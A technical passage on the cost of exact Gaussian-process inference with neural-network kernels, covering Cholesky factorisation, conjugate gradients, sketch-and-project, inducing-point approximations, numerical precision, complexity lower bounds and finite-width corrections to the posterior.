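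Adlam and colleagues compared the squared exponential kernel with the kernel of Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional network with average pooling. For CIFAR-10, the squared exponential kernel took less than one GPU minute and the Myrtle kernel took about 300 GPU hours, at least 18,000 times as long. The Myrtle kernel reduced the test error from around 40% to 10%.

Filling K for 60,000 images takes 300 GPU hours, or about 0.3 milliseconds for each of its 3.6 billion entries. Factorising K takes n/3 operations per entry, so at 10¹² operations per second it would take longer than filling K only if n exceeded about 900 million. For the best-performing neural kernels, the quadratic step of filling K is therefore slower than the cubic factorisation at every dataset size anyone has tried. Filling K for a million images would take about 83,000 GPU hours.

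The memory is also harder to avoid when each entry of K takes a lot of computation. If entries are quick to compute, software can recompute them as needed instead of storing K. Adlam and colleagues found this infeasible for neural kernels, so they computed each entry once and stored it. The blocks of K are independent, so machines in different places can compute them in parallel.

The time needed for average pooling grows with the square of the number of pixels. A pair of 64-by-64 images takes 16 times as long as a pair of 32-by-32 images, and a pair of 224-by-224 images, a common size for ImageNet, takes 2,401 times as long. The choice between the two infinite-width kernels matters less. Lee and colleagues report that the NNGP kernel needs about half the computation and memory of the corresponding NTK, and that it usually predicted better in their image classification tests.

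### Many classes

Treating class labels as regression targets requires one column of targets per class. All columns use the same factorisation of A, so each extra class adds only two triangular solves. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, the solves would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, half a percent of the number needed for the factorisation. Methods that avoid the factorisation have to solve a separate system for each class. As Adlam and colleagues point out, going from 10 classes to 1,000 then means solving 100 times as many systems.

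Exact inference with a softmax likelihood requires high-dimensional integrals, as Chai (2012) notes in *Variational Multinomial Logit Gaussian Process*. The integral has one dimension for each example and class, so 50,000 examples and ten classes give 500,000 dimensions.

*Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) instead uses Laplace's approximation, applied to the outputs rather than the weights. Newton's method finds the most probable outputs by repeatedly fitting a quadratic to the log posterior and moving to the quadratic's maximum. Each fit resembles a regression problem in which every example has its own noise variance. If the current outputs classify an example with near certainty, the likelihood is almost flat there, so the example acts like a very noisy measurement.

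These noise variances differ between classes and change at every step, so the classes can no longer share a factorisation. An efficient implementation factorises one n-by-n matrix per class at each Newton step, and one more to couple the classes. Ten classes and ten steps require 110 factorisations, which take 76 minutes at n = 50,000, compared with 42 seconds for regression on the labels. An implementation that ignored the structure would factorise a single matrix with 500,000 rows at every step, and each factorisation would take 2 TB of memory and almost 12 hours.

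### Rounding errors

Single precision (float32) stores about 7 significant digits in 4 bytes, and double precision (float64) about 16 digits in 8 bytes. Single precision would halve the memory and roughly double the speed, but it is often too inaccurate for kernel matrices because their condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, can be large. The relative error in α can be as large as the condition number times the rounding error of one operation, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double.

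Depth worsens the conditioning of K because it pushes the correlations between inputs towards 1, which makes the rows of K more alike. In the ReLU example, the two eigenvalues of K are 3.22 and 0.78 after one hidden layer, a ratio of 4. After ten hidden layers they are 3.80 and 0.21, a ratio of 19.

Noise lowers the condition number of A by adding s² to every eigenvalue of K. For 50,000 inputs with prior variance 2, the eigenvalues of K add up to 100,000, so none is larger than that. With s² = 0.1, the condition number of A is then at most about one million, which allows a relative error of about 6% in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. When the noise variance is close to zero, it no longer limits the condition number, which then depends on the smallest eigenvalue of K.

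Lee and colleagues derived the dataset size at which rounding errors swamp that eigenvalue. In their measurements, the smaller eigenvalues of neural kernels followed a power law. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue of an n-by-n kernel matrix is about a n i^(−ν), where a and ν are constants, so that the smallest is a n^(1−ν). Rounding errors that behave like independent noise of size r in each entry shift the eigenvalues by about r√(2n). The two quantities are equal at

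n* = (a / (√2 r))^(2/(2ν − 1))

If ν is 1/2 or less, rounding noise never grows as large as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Kernels with fast-decaying eigenvalues, such as those produced by average pooling, fail with the fewest training points. Lee and colleagues found that single precision failed for these kernels at around 10⁴ points, and the formula predicts that double precision will fail at about 10¹⁰. These two sizes imply that ν is close to 2.

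Beyond the critical size, a computed eigenvalue can be negative. The Cholesky factorisation then fails because it requires the square root of a negative number. The usual remedy is to add a larger constant to the diagonal. In the regression formulas this is the same as assuming more noise, so it also changes the predictions. Lee and colleagues tuned the constant separately for each experiment and found that both this tuning and sufficient precision were crucial for comparing the NNGP kernel with the NTK accurately.

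### A cubic algorithm for a problem that is not cubic

The exponent 3 belongs to the standard Cholesky algorithm. To see how to do better, split A into blocks of half the size:

- Factorise the top left block, A₁₁ = C₁₁C₁₁ᵀ.
- Compute the bottom left block of C, which is C₂₁ = A₂₁(C₁₁ᵀ)⁻¹.
- Factorise A₂₂ − C₂₁C₂₁ᵀ, which gives C₂₂.

This replaces one factorisation with two of half the size and some matrix multiplications. The same step applies recursively to the smaller factorisations and to the triangular inverse. A fast algorithm for multiplying matrices therefore gives an equally fast one for factorising them, up to a constant factor.

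The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in n^(ω + o(1)) arithmetic operations, where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as n grows. The schoolbook method has exponent 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two block matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81, when applied recursively. By 2026 researchers had reduced the upper bound on ω to 2.3712. According to Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, the fastest known methods for solving an n-by-n linear system also take n^(ω + o(1)) operations.

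In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another derivation, valid over every field, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof could not give a smaller exponent. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument, which is by contradiction. If an algorithm had a smaller exponent, networks that test whether all the words in a list are distinct could be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in the proof assistant Lean.

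For a million training points, n^(9/4) is 3.2 × 10¹³, about 10,000 times less than n³/3. If the constant in front were 1, the factorisation would take 32 seconds instead of almost four days, but the constant is far larger. OpenAI's first proof of the upper bound did not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one that computes c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications. It can get as close as desired to an exponent of 2.367 with c = 10, and to 9/4 as c grows. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. At a million points, it would have to use fewer than about 10,000 n^(9/4) operations to beat Cholesky.

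The lower bound also applies to one part of exact inference, the determinant in the marginal likelihood. In 1983 Baur and Strassen showed that any arithmetic program that computes a function can be extended to compute all its partial derivatives with only a constant factor more operations. The derivatives of a determinant with respect to the matrix entries give the inverse matrix, and a fast method for inverses gives a fast method for products. So no arithmetic program can compute the determinants of arbitrary matrices with an exponent below 9/4. This argument does not cover the posterior mean, which requires solving only a single linear system.

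Fast multiplication does not reduce memory use, since any method that stores K needs about n² numbers. However, the training data consist of only n inputs with d entries each, so an algorithm might avoid storing K. This is easy for some networks. For example, with one hidden layer, ten input dimensions and a quadratic φ, Bayesian linear regression on the 66 polynomial coefficients gives exactly the same posterior in about 66² × n operations, or 4 × 10⁹ for a million points. ReLU and other non-polynomial functions do not allow this shortcut, because their kernel matrices generally have full rank.

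### Is quadratic time necessary?

Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017), in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a lower bound for kernel regression that holds for every algorithm, including those that never form K. The bound assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is unproved. Informally, SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula with v variables can be satisfied is much faster than trying all 2^v assignments. If SETH holds, computing the sum of the entries of K⁻¹ to very high accuracy takes almost quadratic time, n^(2 − o(1)). When all targets equal 1 and there is no noise, this sum is the sum of the coefficients α, so computing α must take almost quadratic time too.

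The proofs turn a search problem into a kernel problem. The search problem is to decide, given two sets of n binary vectors, whether any vector in one set differs from any vector in the other in fewer than t positions. Under SETH, this takes almost quadratic time once the vectors have somewhat more than log n entries. If b is large enough in the Gaussian kernel exp(−b|x − x′|²), the kernel value of a single close pair is larger than the sum of the values of all pairs that are not close.

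Backurs and colleagues explain the next step for support vector machines, another kernel method. They solve the problem for each set alone and then for both sets together. The optimal value for the combined set is almost exactly the sum of the other two unless there is a close pair. A fast and accurate solver would therefore find close pairs quickly and refute SETH.

The theorem requires extreme accuracy because the solver has to detect a tiny difference. The permitted relative error shrinks faster than exp(−log² n), which is about 10⁻⁵¹ for n = 50,000, far smaller than any relative difference double precision can represent. The theorem also assumes a Gaussian kernel, zero noise and worst-case data, so it is weak evidence about regression with an NNGP kernel and realistic noise.

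Later results relax some of these conditions. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) extends the hardness results to a much broader set of kernels. *Even Faster Kernel Matrix Linear Algebra via Density Estimation* (2025) considers products vᵀKw, where K is a Gaussian kernel matrix and v and w have no negative entries. Under SETH, computing such a product takes almost quadratic time even when the permitted relative error shrinks only as a power of n. The running time also depends on the signs of the entries. Multiplying a kernel matrix by a vector with no negative entries takes less than quadratic time at moderate accuracy, but under SETH the same task takes almost quadratic time for a closely related matrix and vectors of mixed sign. The coefficients α usually have mixed signs, as they do in the two-point example.

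Backurs and colleagues note that their theorems do not rule out faster methods when the data have low-dimensional structure or when the user accepts a less accurate answer. They think this explains the wide variety of approximate kernel methods, since no single algorithm is likely to be fast, highly accurate and reliable on every dataset.

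## Cheaper ways to compute the posterior and what they give up

*Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (2025) divides methods that avoid the Cholesky factorisation into iterative methods, which keep the exact posterior but solve its linear system to limited accuracy, and sparse methods, which approximate the posterior itself. Another option is to use a finite network with fixed random hidden weights, since the exact posterior of its last layer is quick to compute when the width N is well below n.

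### Conjugate gradients

The solution α of Aα = y, where A = K + s²I, is also the vector v that minimises ½vᵀAv − vᵀy. The method of conjugate gradients starts from v = 0, takes y as its first search direction, and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply A by the search direction p.
2. Move v along p to the lowest point on that line, and update the residual y − Av.
3. Add a multiple of p to the new residual to get the next direction, choosing the multiple so that later moves do not undo earlier ones.

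After t steps, v is the best solution in a t-dimensional subspace, so n steps give the exact answer if there are no rounding errors. Each step multiplies a vector by A once, which takes about 2n² operations. For the two ReLU inputs with targets 1 and 2 and noise variance 0.1, one step gives v = (0.325, 0.651) and two steps give (−0.115, 1.019), the same α as the Cholesky method. At the test input halfway between them, the predicted mean is 1.72 after one step and 1.59 after two.

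The number of steps depends on the condition number κ of A. In the worst case, reducing the error to 1% takes about 2.6√κ steps. With prior variance 2 and noise variance 0.1, κ is at most about 20n, so a million points need at most about 12,000 steps. At 10¹² operations per second, these take 6.6 hours, compared with 3.9 days for the factorisation. For fixed noise, the worst-case time therefore grows as n^2.5, compared with n³ for the factorisation. If the noise is close to zero, κ can be far larger and the advantage can disappear.

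Preconditioning reduces the number of steps. It uses a matrix P that resembles A but is easy to invert, and solves P⁻¹Aα = P⁻¹y, which has the same solution. The usual choice comes from a partial Cholesky factorisation with pivoting. At each stage, the algorithm picks the training point whose function value is most uncertain given the points already picked, and it stops after r columns. The result is an n-by-r matrix C for which CCᵀ approximates K, and P is CCᵀ + s²I. This takes only r rows of K and order nr² operations. Applying P⁻¹ to a vector v is fast because of the Woodbury identity,

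(CCᵀ + s²I)⁻¹ v = [v − C (CᵀC + s²I)⁻¹ Cᵀv] / s²

which replaces an n-by-n inverse with an r-by-r one.

The condition number of P⁻¹A is at most 1 + τ/s², where τ is the sum of the diagonal entries of K − CCᵀ, the part of K that the r columns miss. For the squared exponential kernel, a theorem in *GPyTorch* (2018) implies that convergence improves exponentially with r. The eigenvalues of neural kernels follow a power law, so they fall much more slowly. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², an ideal preconditioner of rank 100 would still lower the condition number by a factor of up to 10,000 and the number of steps by a factor of up to 100.

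### A million points without storing K

Conjugate gradients uses A only in matrix-vector products, so a program never has to hold all of K in memory. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, split the rows of K into blocks. For each block, a GPU computes the kernel entries, multiplies them by the search direction, keeps the result and discards the entries. Apart from the data, the preconditioner and one block, the method stores four vectors of length n, which take 32 MB for a million points in double precision. Several GPUs can share the blocks and exchange only vectors, whereas a distributed Cholesky factorisation exchanges order n² numbers.

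*LightGP* (Fang, 2026) measured the saving on a consumer GPU with 12 GB of memory. The Cholesky method would exhaust that memory at about 35,000 points. Conjugate gradients without a stored matrix used 151 MB at every size from 1,000 to 50,000 points. A single product with 100,000 points and four input dimensions took 0.2 seconds.

Wang and colleagues' largest dataset, drawn from records of household electricity use, has 1,311,539 training points with nine inputs each. On eight GPUs, fitting the hyperparameters took only 72 minutes, mainly because they first tuned on 10,000 points and then took just three gradient steps on the full data. Preparing for prediction took another 3.4 hours, after which one GPU computed 1,000 means and variances in about a second. Predictions needed a residual of at most 1% of the size of y. During fitting, they allowed a residual as large as y itself, a tolerance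 that the starting point v = 0 already meets, and this had little effect on the final model.

They compared this method on twelve datasets with two inducing-point methods, which approximate K using a small set of representative points. Conjugate gradients with the full kernel had the lowest root-mean-square error on ten of the datasets. On a road dataset with 278,319 points, its error was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for the better approximation. On three datasets, the full kernel trained on less than a quarter of the data had lower error than both approximations trained on all of it.

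The results for error bars are less favourable. On seven of the twelve datasets, an inducing-point method had a better negative log-likelihood than the full kernel, a score that also penalises error bars of the wrong size. On the electricity data, the full kernel scored −0.15 and the inducing-point method −1.01, where lower is better. Much of this gap comes from the solver, because Wang and colleagues kept the noise variance at 0.1 or more so that A would be better conditioned. The average squared error was only 0.003, but with a noise variance of 0.1, no prediction can score below −0.23.

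### Updating a block of coefficients at a time

Each step of conjugate gradients uses every entry of K before changing any coefficient. In *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025) instead change a few coefficients at a time. Each step of sketch-and-project picks b training points at random and solves the b corresponding equations exactly for their coefficients, holding the others fixed. This takes order bn + b³ operations instead of n². Their practical version, ADASAP, speeds up each block's solve with a low-rank approximation, adds momentum, and spreads the work over several GPUs.

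They tested it on six datasets, giving every method the same number of passes over K. Each target has standard deviation 1, so always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Dataset | Points | Passes | Error, ADASAP | Error, conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yolanda | 360,000 | 50 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| song | 464,000 | 50 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| benzene | 565,000 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.141 |
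| malonaldehyde | 894,000 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.273 |
| acsincome | 1.50 million | 20 | 0.789 | 0.875 |
| houseelec | 1.84 million | 20 | 0.027 | 1.278 |

Each pass is one step of conjugate gradients, so on the last dataset conjugate gradients ran for only 20 steps and ended up worse than the average. The table compares the methods on a fixed budget and does not show how well conjugate gradients would do if run to convergence.

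Rathore and colleagues also predicted the duration of New York taxi rides from 331 million examples. In one pass over the data, ADASAP reached an error of 0.50. The next-best method, which updates randomly chosen coefficients without solving for them jointly, reached 0.52. ADASAP reached that error 14 hours sooner, in 45% less time, which implies about 17 hours instead of 31. Conjugate gradients ran out of memory because its preconditioner alone needed 130 GB and each GPU had 48 GB.

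Their theorem explains why a few passes can be enough. The posterior mean depends most on the directions in which K has its largest eigenvalues. After t steps, the error in those directions at first falls as 1/t, at a rate that need not depend on the smallest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent above 1, computing the part of the mean in the ℓ leading directions to a fixed accuracy takes order n² + nℓ² operations, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes exact block solves, a special block-sampling scheme, and averaging over the later steps. ADASAP uses approximate solves and uniform sampling, and the experiments omitted the averaging, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the results above.

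### Variances, samples and the marginal likelihood

Solving for α gives only the posterior mean. The variance at x∗ requires A⁻¹k∗, a separate linear system for every test input. For 50,000 training points and 10,000 test inputs, 100 steps of conjugate gradients per input would take 83 minutes, while the Cholesky method takes 42 seconds to factorise A and 25 to compute the variances. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work by storing reusable vectors in advance, as part of their 3.4 hours of preparation.

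Posterior samples need fewer solves. To draw one, take a random function f from the prior and a random noise vector ζ with variance s², and compute

f(x∗) + k∗ᵀ A⁻¹ (y − f(X) − ζ)

The formula treats f(X) + ζ as simulated measurements and corrects f using the difference between the real targets and the simulated ones. Each sample takes one linear solve, however many test inputs there are. For an NNGP, a very wide network with random weights gives an approximate draw of f. Rathore and colleagues estimated their error bars from 64 samples, which determine a variance only to within about 18%. For the taxi data, they didn't have enough memory for these samples and reported no error bars.

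The marginal likelihood also requires log det A, which conjugate gradients does not compute directly. The standard estimate uses random vectors z whose entries are +1 or −1, because the average of zᵀ(log A)z equals log det A. For the two-input example, z = (1, 1) gives 2.40 and z = (1, −1) gives −0.25. Their average is 1.07, the correct value, but either one alone is far off. In practice, each zᵀ(log A)z needs its own series of matrix-vector products. *Preconditioning for Scalable Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) explains that a preconditioner P reduces the noise because log det P has an exact and fast formula, so random vectors have to estimate only the difference between log det A and log det P.

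Using more random vectors does not remove the bias from stopping early. *Barely Biased Learning for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) cites an earlier finding that the usual estimator gives an upper bound on the log-determinant, which lowers the estimated marginal likelihood. Stopping early also underestimates the quadratic term, which raises the estimate. In the two-input example, yᵀv is 1.63 after one step, while the exact yᵀA⁻¹y is 1.92. The two errors need not cancel, and because they vary with the hyperparameters, they can change which hyperparameters look best.

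### Why neural kernels have to be stored

Recomputing K at every step works only if its entries are quick to compute. Fang's GPU computed 10 billion entries of a squared exponential kernel in 0.2 seconds, or 20 trillionths of a second each. An entry of the Myrtle kernel takes about 0.3 milliseconds, some 15 million times as long. At that speed, each step of conjugate gradients on 60,000 images would take another 300 GPU hours. Sketch-and-project does not help, because a single pass still computes every entry, which would take about a million GPU years for the taxi data.

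Adlam and colleagues therefore ran conjugate gradients on their stored 100 TB kernel for five million images. A central machine sent the search direction to worker machines, each of which multiplied it by its own block of K. With many workers, sending the whole vector to each one became a bottleneck, so they also split K by columns and sent each worker only the piece it needed. The arithmetic for 100 steps at this size takes 83 minutes at 10¹² operations per second. Reading the matrix takes much longer. A single machine that reads 10 GB per second would need almost three hours per step, so K has to fit in the combined memory of many machines or sit on very fast disks.

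They needed double precision, and the preconditioner was critical to convergence. Changing the hyperparameters requires recomputing K, so for their tests on proteins and small molecules they tuned them on only 2,000 to 2,500 examples. They solved for the posterior mean and left the marginal likelihood and predictive variances as open challenges.

### Low-rank and inducing-point methods

A low-rank method chooses r representative inputs, known as inducing points or anchors, and replaces K with

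Q = K_XZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_ZX

where K_XZ holds the kernel values between the n training inputs and the r inducing points, and K_ZZ holds those among the inducing points. By the Woodbury identity, a system with Q + s²I takes order nr² operations and nr numbers of memory. The method also needs only about nr kernel entries, which matters more than the linear algebra when the kernel is slow to compute.

The missing part, K − Q, is the posterior covariance of the training outputs after noise-free measurements at the inducing points. The approximation therefore discards any variation in the function that its values at the inducing points cannot predict. In the ReLU example, with a single inducing point at x, the approximate prior variance at x′ is 1.218²/2 = 0.74 instead of 2. If a measurement at x gives 1 with noise variance 0.1, the subset-of-regressors method, which also uses Q for test inputs, gives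 the correct mean at x′, 0.58, but a variance of 0.035 instead of 1.29. The variational methods that Wang and colleagues tested add the missing 1.26 back, so they do not have this particular fault.

The error that a low-rank approximation introduces in the posterior mean depends on the noise variance s². At the training inputs, the exact posterior mean keeps a fraction λ/(λ + s²) of the targets' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, so discarding eigenvalues far below s² changes little. For example, with 1.6 million training points, prior variance 2, and the i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i², only about 4,400 eigenvalues exceed the noise variance when s² = 0.1. About 1.4 million exceed it when s² = 10⁻⁶, so no approximation of small rank can replace the full kernel in that case.

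Adlam and colleagues worked close to this second case because they added only about 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal. They compared conjugate gradients with four approximations on 1.6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The subset of regressors and the Nyström method are low-rank, and the Nyström method uses Q for the training points only. The block-diagonal approximation sets the covariance between different groups of images to zero, and the Bayesian committee machine combines separate regressions on each group. Every approximation improved as its rank or group size grew, and the two low-rank methods did best. But even at a rank or group size of 50,000, close to the limit of a standard CPU, all four had clearly larger errors than conjugate gradients, which classified 89.5% of held-out images correctly. At that rank, the low-rank methods compute about 6% of the entries that the full symmetric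 matrix requires.

When regression data are noisier, the gains from a higher rank level off sooner. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves used the Nyström method, with a kernel derived from a one-hidden-layer network, to predict songs' release years from 90 audio features.

| Rank | Time | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 s | 10.26 |
| 2,000 | 17 s | 9.95 |
| 3,000 | 41 s | 9.69 |
| 4,000 | 93 s | 9.59 |
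| 5,000 | 180 s | 9.68 |

Always predicting the average year gives an error of about 10.9 years, so all these models are weak. At rank 4,000 the error is 0.88 standard deviations of the target. On the same songs, Rathore and colleagues reached 0.75 with the full matrix of a different kernel. The difference could come from the kernel, the rank or the tuning. The choice of inducing points also matters. In a simulation with 80 input dimensions and 10,000 points, using the first 500 points in the dataset as inducing points gave an error of 0.71, and spreading the inducing points out with a clustering method lowered it to 0.66.

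Another way to make K easy to work with is to choose a kernel that is zero for most pairs of inputs. *gp2Scale* (2025) reports exact inference on 10 million points with such kernels, and *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces training to order n log² n operations. Both methods are exact for the kernels they use, but those are not network kernels, so a user who switches to them gives up the network prior. The ReLU kernel without biases, for example, is zero after one hidden layer only for inputs that point in opposite directions.

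### The weight-space form

A finite network can also serve as a low-rank approximation to its own limit. Draw the hidden weights once from the prior and hold them fixed. The output is then a Gaussian process with kernel matrix GGᵀ, where G is again the n-by-N matrix of features gⱼ(xᵢ), the scaled outputs of the last hidden layer. With g∗ as the column of features at x∗, the usual formula gives the mean g∗ᵀGᵀ(GGᵀ + s²I)⁻¹y. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

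Gᵀ (GGᵀ + s²I) = (GᵀG + s²I) Gᵀ

Multiplying by the two inverses moves Gᵀ to the other side of the inverse and turns an n-by-n problem into an N-by-N one:

mean of f(x∗) = g∗ᵀ (GᵀG + s²I)⁻¹ Gᵀy

variance of f(x∗) = s² g∗ᵀ (GᵀG + s²I)⁻¹ g∗

log det(GGᵀ + s²I) = (n − N) log s² + log det(GᵀG + s²I)

For a single feature with values 1 and 2 at two training inputs, targets 1 and 2, and s² = 0.1, GᵀG + s² = 5.1. At a test input where the feature is 3, the mean is 3 × 5/5.1 = 2.94 and the variance is 0.1 × 9/5.1 = 0.18. The function-space formulas give the same numbers but require inverting a two-by-two matrix.

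Forming GᵀG takes nN² operations and factorising it takes N³/3. A program can add up GᵀG over batches of data, so it never has to store G. Computing the features takes n passes through the network, not a kernel value for every pair of inputs, which is a large saving for convolutional networks with average pooling. For a million training points, leaving out the time to compute the features or the kernel, the linear algebra takes:

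| Method | Time at 10¹² operations per second | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000 | 1 second | 8 MB |
| N = 10,000 | 100 seconds | 0.8 GB |
| N = 100,000 | 2.9 hours | 80 GB |
| Exact NNGP | 3.9 days | 8 TB |

This is faster than factorising the n × n NNGP kernel matrix only when the width N is below about 0.53n. But the convergence theorems assume that n stays fixed while N grows, so the limit is least certain to describe the network at the widths that save time.

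Inference is exact for the last layer but leaves out uncertainty about the hidden weights, which makes the posterior overconfident. With N features, n training points and noise variance s², the average posterior variance at the training inputs is at most s²N/n. For N = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and s² = 0.1, this bound is 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01, even if no combination of the features comes close to the true function.

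In a full Bayesian network, the data would also make some hidden weights more probable than others, in proportion to the marginal likelihood of the targets given G, which the N-by-N factorisation also provides. A user could draw many sets of hidden weights, solve the last layer for each, and average the predictions in proportion to the marginal likelihoods. With enough draws, this gives the full posterior. But the log marginal likelihood is a sum of n contributions, so for large n it can differ by hundreds or thousands between draws, and the best draw then gets nearly all the weight. The average becomes the prediction of a single network whose features came from the prior and did not adapt to the targets.

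## How finite width changes the posterior

Because the kernel matrix K̂ = GGᵀ is random at finite width, the prior over functions is a mixture of Gaussian processes. Conditioning on data reweights this mixture by the marginal likelihood of the targets under each kernel. The kernels differ between draws only by order 1/√N, but with many training points even small differences change the marginal likelihood a great deal.

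### One linear hidden layer

The reweighting is easy to work out when φ is the identity and there are no biases. Helias and colleagues fix the output weights and leave the hidden weights random. The output f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ (uⱼ·x) is then a sum of N independent Gaussian processes, and its kernel is that of a single hidden unit multiplied by Σⱼ vⱼ². Relative to the NNGP kernel, the factor is

Q = (1/N) Σⱼ εⱼ²

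where the εⱼ are the standard normal variables from the derivation of the limit. The prior is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel QK, where Q is a single random number. NQ has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, so Q has mean 1 and variance 2/N. At width 200 its standard deviation is 0.1.

Now condition on n targets without noise. The kernel matrix K must be invertible, which for a linear network requires at least as many input dimensions as training points. Given Q, the targets have covariance QK. Let a = n/N be the load, and let

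r = yᵀK⁻¹y / n

which compares the size of the targets with what the infinite-width prior expects. Targets drawn from that prior would give r close to 1, while r = 4 means that they are about twice as large as expected. Adding the log marginal likelihood to the log density of Q gives

log p(Q | y) = ½ [(N − n) log Q − NQ − n r/Q] + constant

apart from a term that does not grow with N. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 2Q²/N gives an equation for the most probable Q:

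Q² − (1 − a)Q − a r = 0

| Load a | Q for r = 0.25 | Q for r = 1 | Q for r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1 | 3.26 |

At low load Q stays near its prior value of 1, and at high load it approaches r. With 200 training points, a width of 200 and r = 4, raising Q from 1 to 2 increases the log marginal likelihood by 131 and lowers the log prior density by 31. The increase is proportional to n and the decrease to N, so the best value of Q depends on n and N only through n/N. The standard deviation of Q is about 0.1 under both the prior and the posterior, so the data have moved Q by ten prior standard deviations.

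The posterior mean does not change, because Q cancels:

k∗ᵀQ (QK)⁻¹ y = k∗ᵀK⁻¹y

The posterior variance is the NNGP variance multiplied by Q. In the example, the error bars are 1.41 times as wide as in the limit; with r = 0.25 they would be 0.71 times as wide. Caporali and colleagues get a similar effect by putting a prior on the scale of the kernel. Here the architecture supplies the prior, and the width determines how narrow it is.

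With noise of variance s², the matrix in the regression formulas becomes QK + s²I = Q(K + (s²/Q)I). The posterior mean is the NNGP mean for a noise variance of s²/Q, so a larger Q makes the network follow the data more closely. Q maximises the sum of (N/2)(log Q − Q) and the log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel QK. Helias and colleagues point out that this value of Q is also the most probable squared length of the output weight vector (in units of σ_w²). They warn that using only the most probable Q ignores its fluctuations, which noticeably change the predictions in some settings.

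### Leading corrections for nonlinear networks

For a nonlinear φ, K̂ can vary in shape as well as in scale, so one number no longer describes it exactly. If K̂ stays close to K, however, the reweighting simplifies. Let O be any quantity that depends only on the hidden layers, such as an entry of K̂. To first order, its posterior mean is its prior mean plus its prior covariance with the log marginal likelihood:

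E[O | y] ≈ E[O] + ½ Σᵢⱼ (αα ᵀ − A⁻¹)ᵢⱼ Cov(O, K̂ᵢⱼ)

where A = K + s²I and α = A⁻¹y are the matrix and coefficients from the regression formulas. The factor ½(ααᵀ − A⁻¹) is the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to the kernel matrix. The covariances are of order 1/N, so the correction is too.

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, conjecture that this formula holds for any architecture with a Gaussian process limit, a linear output layer and a Gaussian likelihood. The correction grows in proportion to the number of outputs. The formula assumes that the dataset and the number of outputs stay fixed as the width grows and that the depth is small compared with the width. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use an expansion without bounding the remainder, and they note that it could miss effects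 that no such expansion captures.

In a linear network with weight variance 1, one output and no noise, the average kernel of hidden layer ℓ is approximately

K + (ℓ/N)(yyᵀ − K)

The hidden-layer kernels therefore move from the similarities between inputs towards those between targets, and the kernels of later layers move further. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained linear networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 MNIST images. The change in the kernel shrank as 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and 1,000 images, the changes also shrank as 1/N when all layers widened together. When the middle layer stayed narrow while the others widened, the changes in that layer and the one after it hardly shrank. This fits the result of Agrawal and colleagues that a network with a bottleneck does not become a Gaussian process.

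*Non-Gaussian Processes and Neural Networks at Finite Widths* (Yaida, 2019) derives the 1/N correction to the posterior mean for any activation function φ by tracking the correction to the kernel and the excess fourth moment of the pre-activations from layer to layer. With a single input, the corrected prior matched simulated networks down to widths of about 10 for linear networks and 30 for ReLU. The calculation assumes noise-free targets, a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and a ratio of depth to width well below 1.

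In the Gaussian process limit the posterior mean is proportional to the targets, but the correction also contains products of three targets. The two ReLU inputs at 60 degrees show the effect. With one hidden layer and a measurement y at x with noise variance 0.1, expanding the mixture to first order changes the mean at x′ by about

(0.37y − 0.058y³) / N

At width 100, the finite-width correction raises the posterior mean from 0.580 to 0.583 when y = 1 and lowers it from 5.80 to 5.26 when y = 10. The first-order formula for the kernel is already unreliable at y = 10, because it raises K̂ at x from 2 to 4.2, and the formula is accurate only when K̂ stays close to K.

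In a linear network the leading correction to the posterior mean is zero, as Yaida found and as the cancellation of Q implies. The expansion of Q becomes less accurate as data accumulate. For a small load a, the quadratic equation gives Q ≈ 1 + a(r − 1). With r = 4, this approximation gives 1.3 at load 0.1, where the correct value is 1.23. It gives 4 instead of 2 at load 1, and 31 instead of 3.26 at load 10. Corrections in powers of 1/N therefore suit networks much wider than the number of training points.

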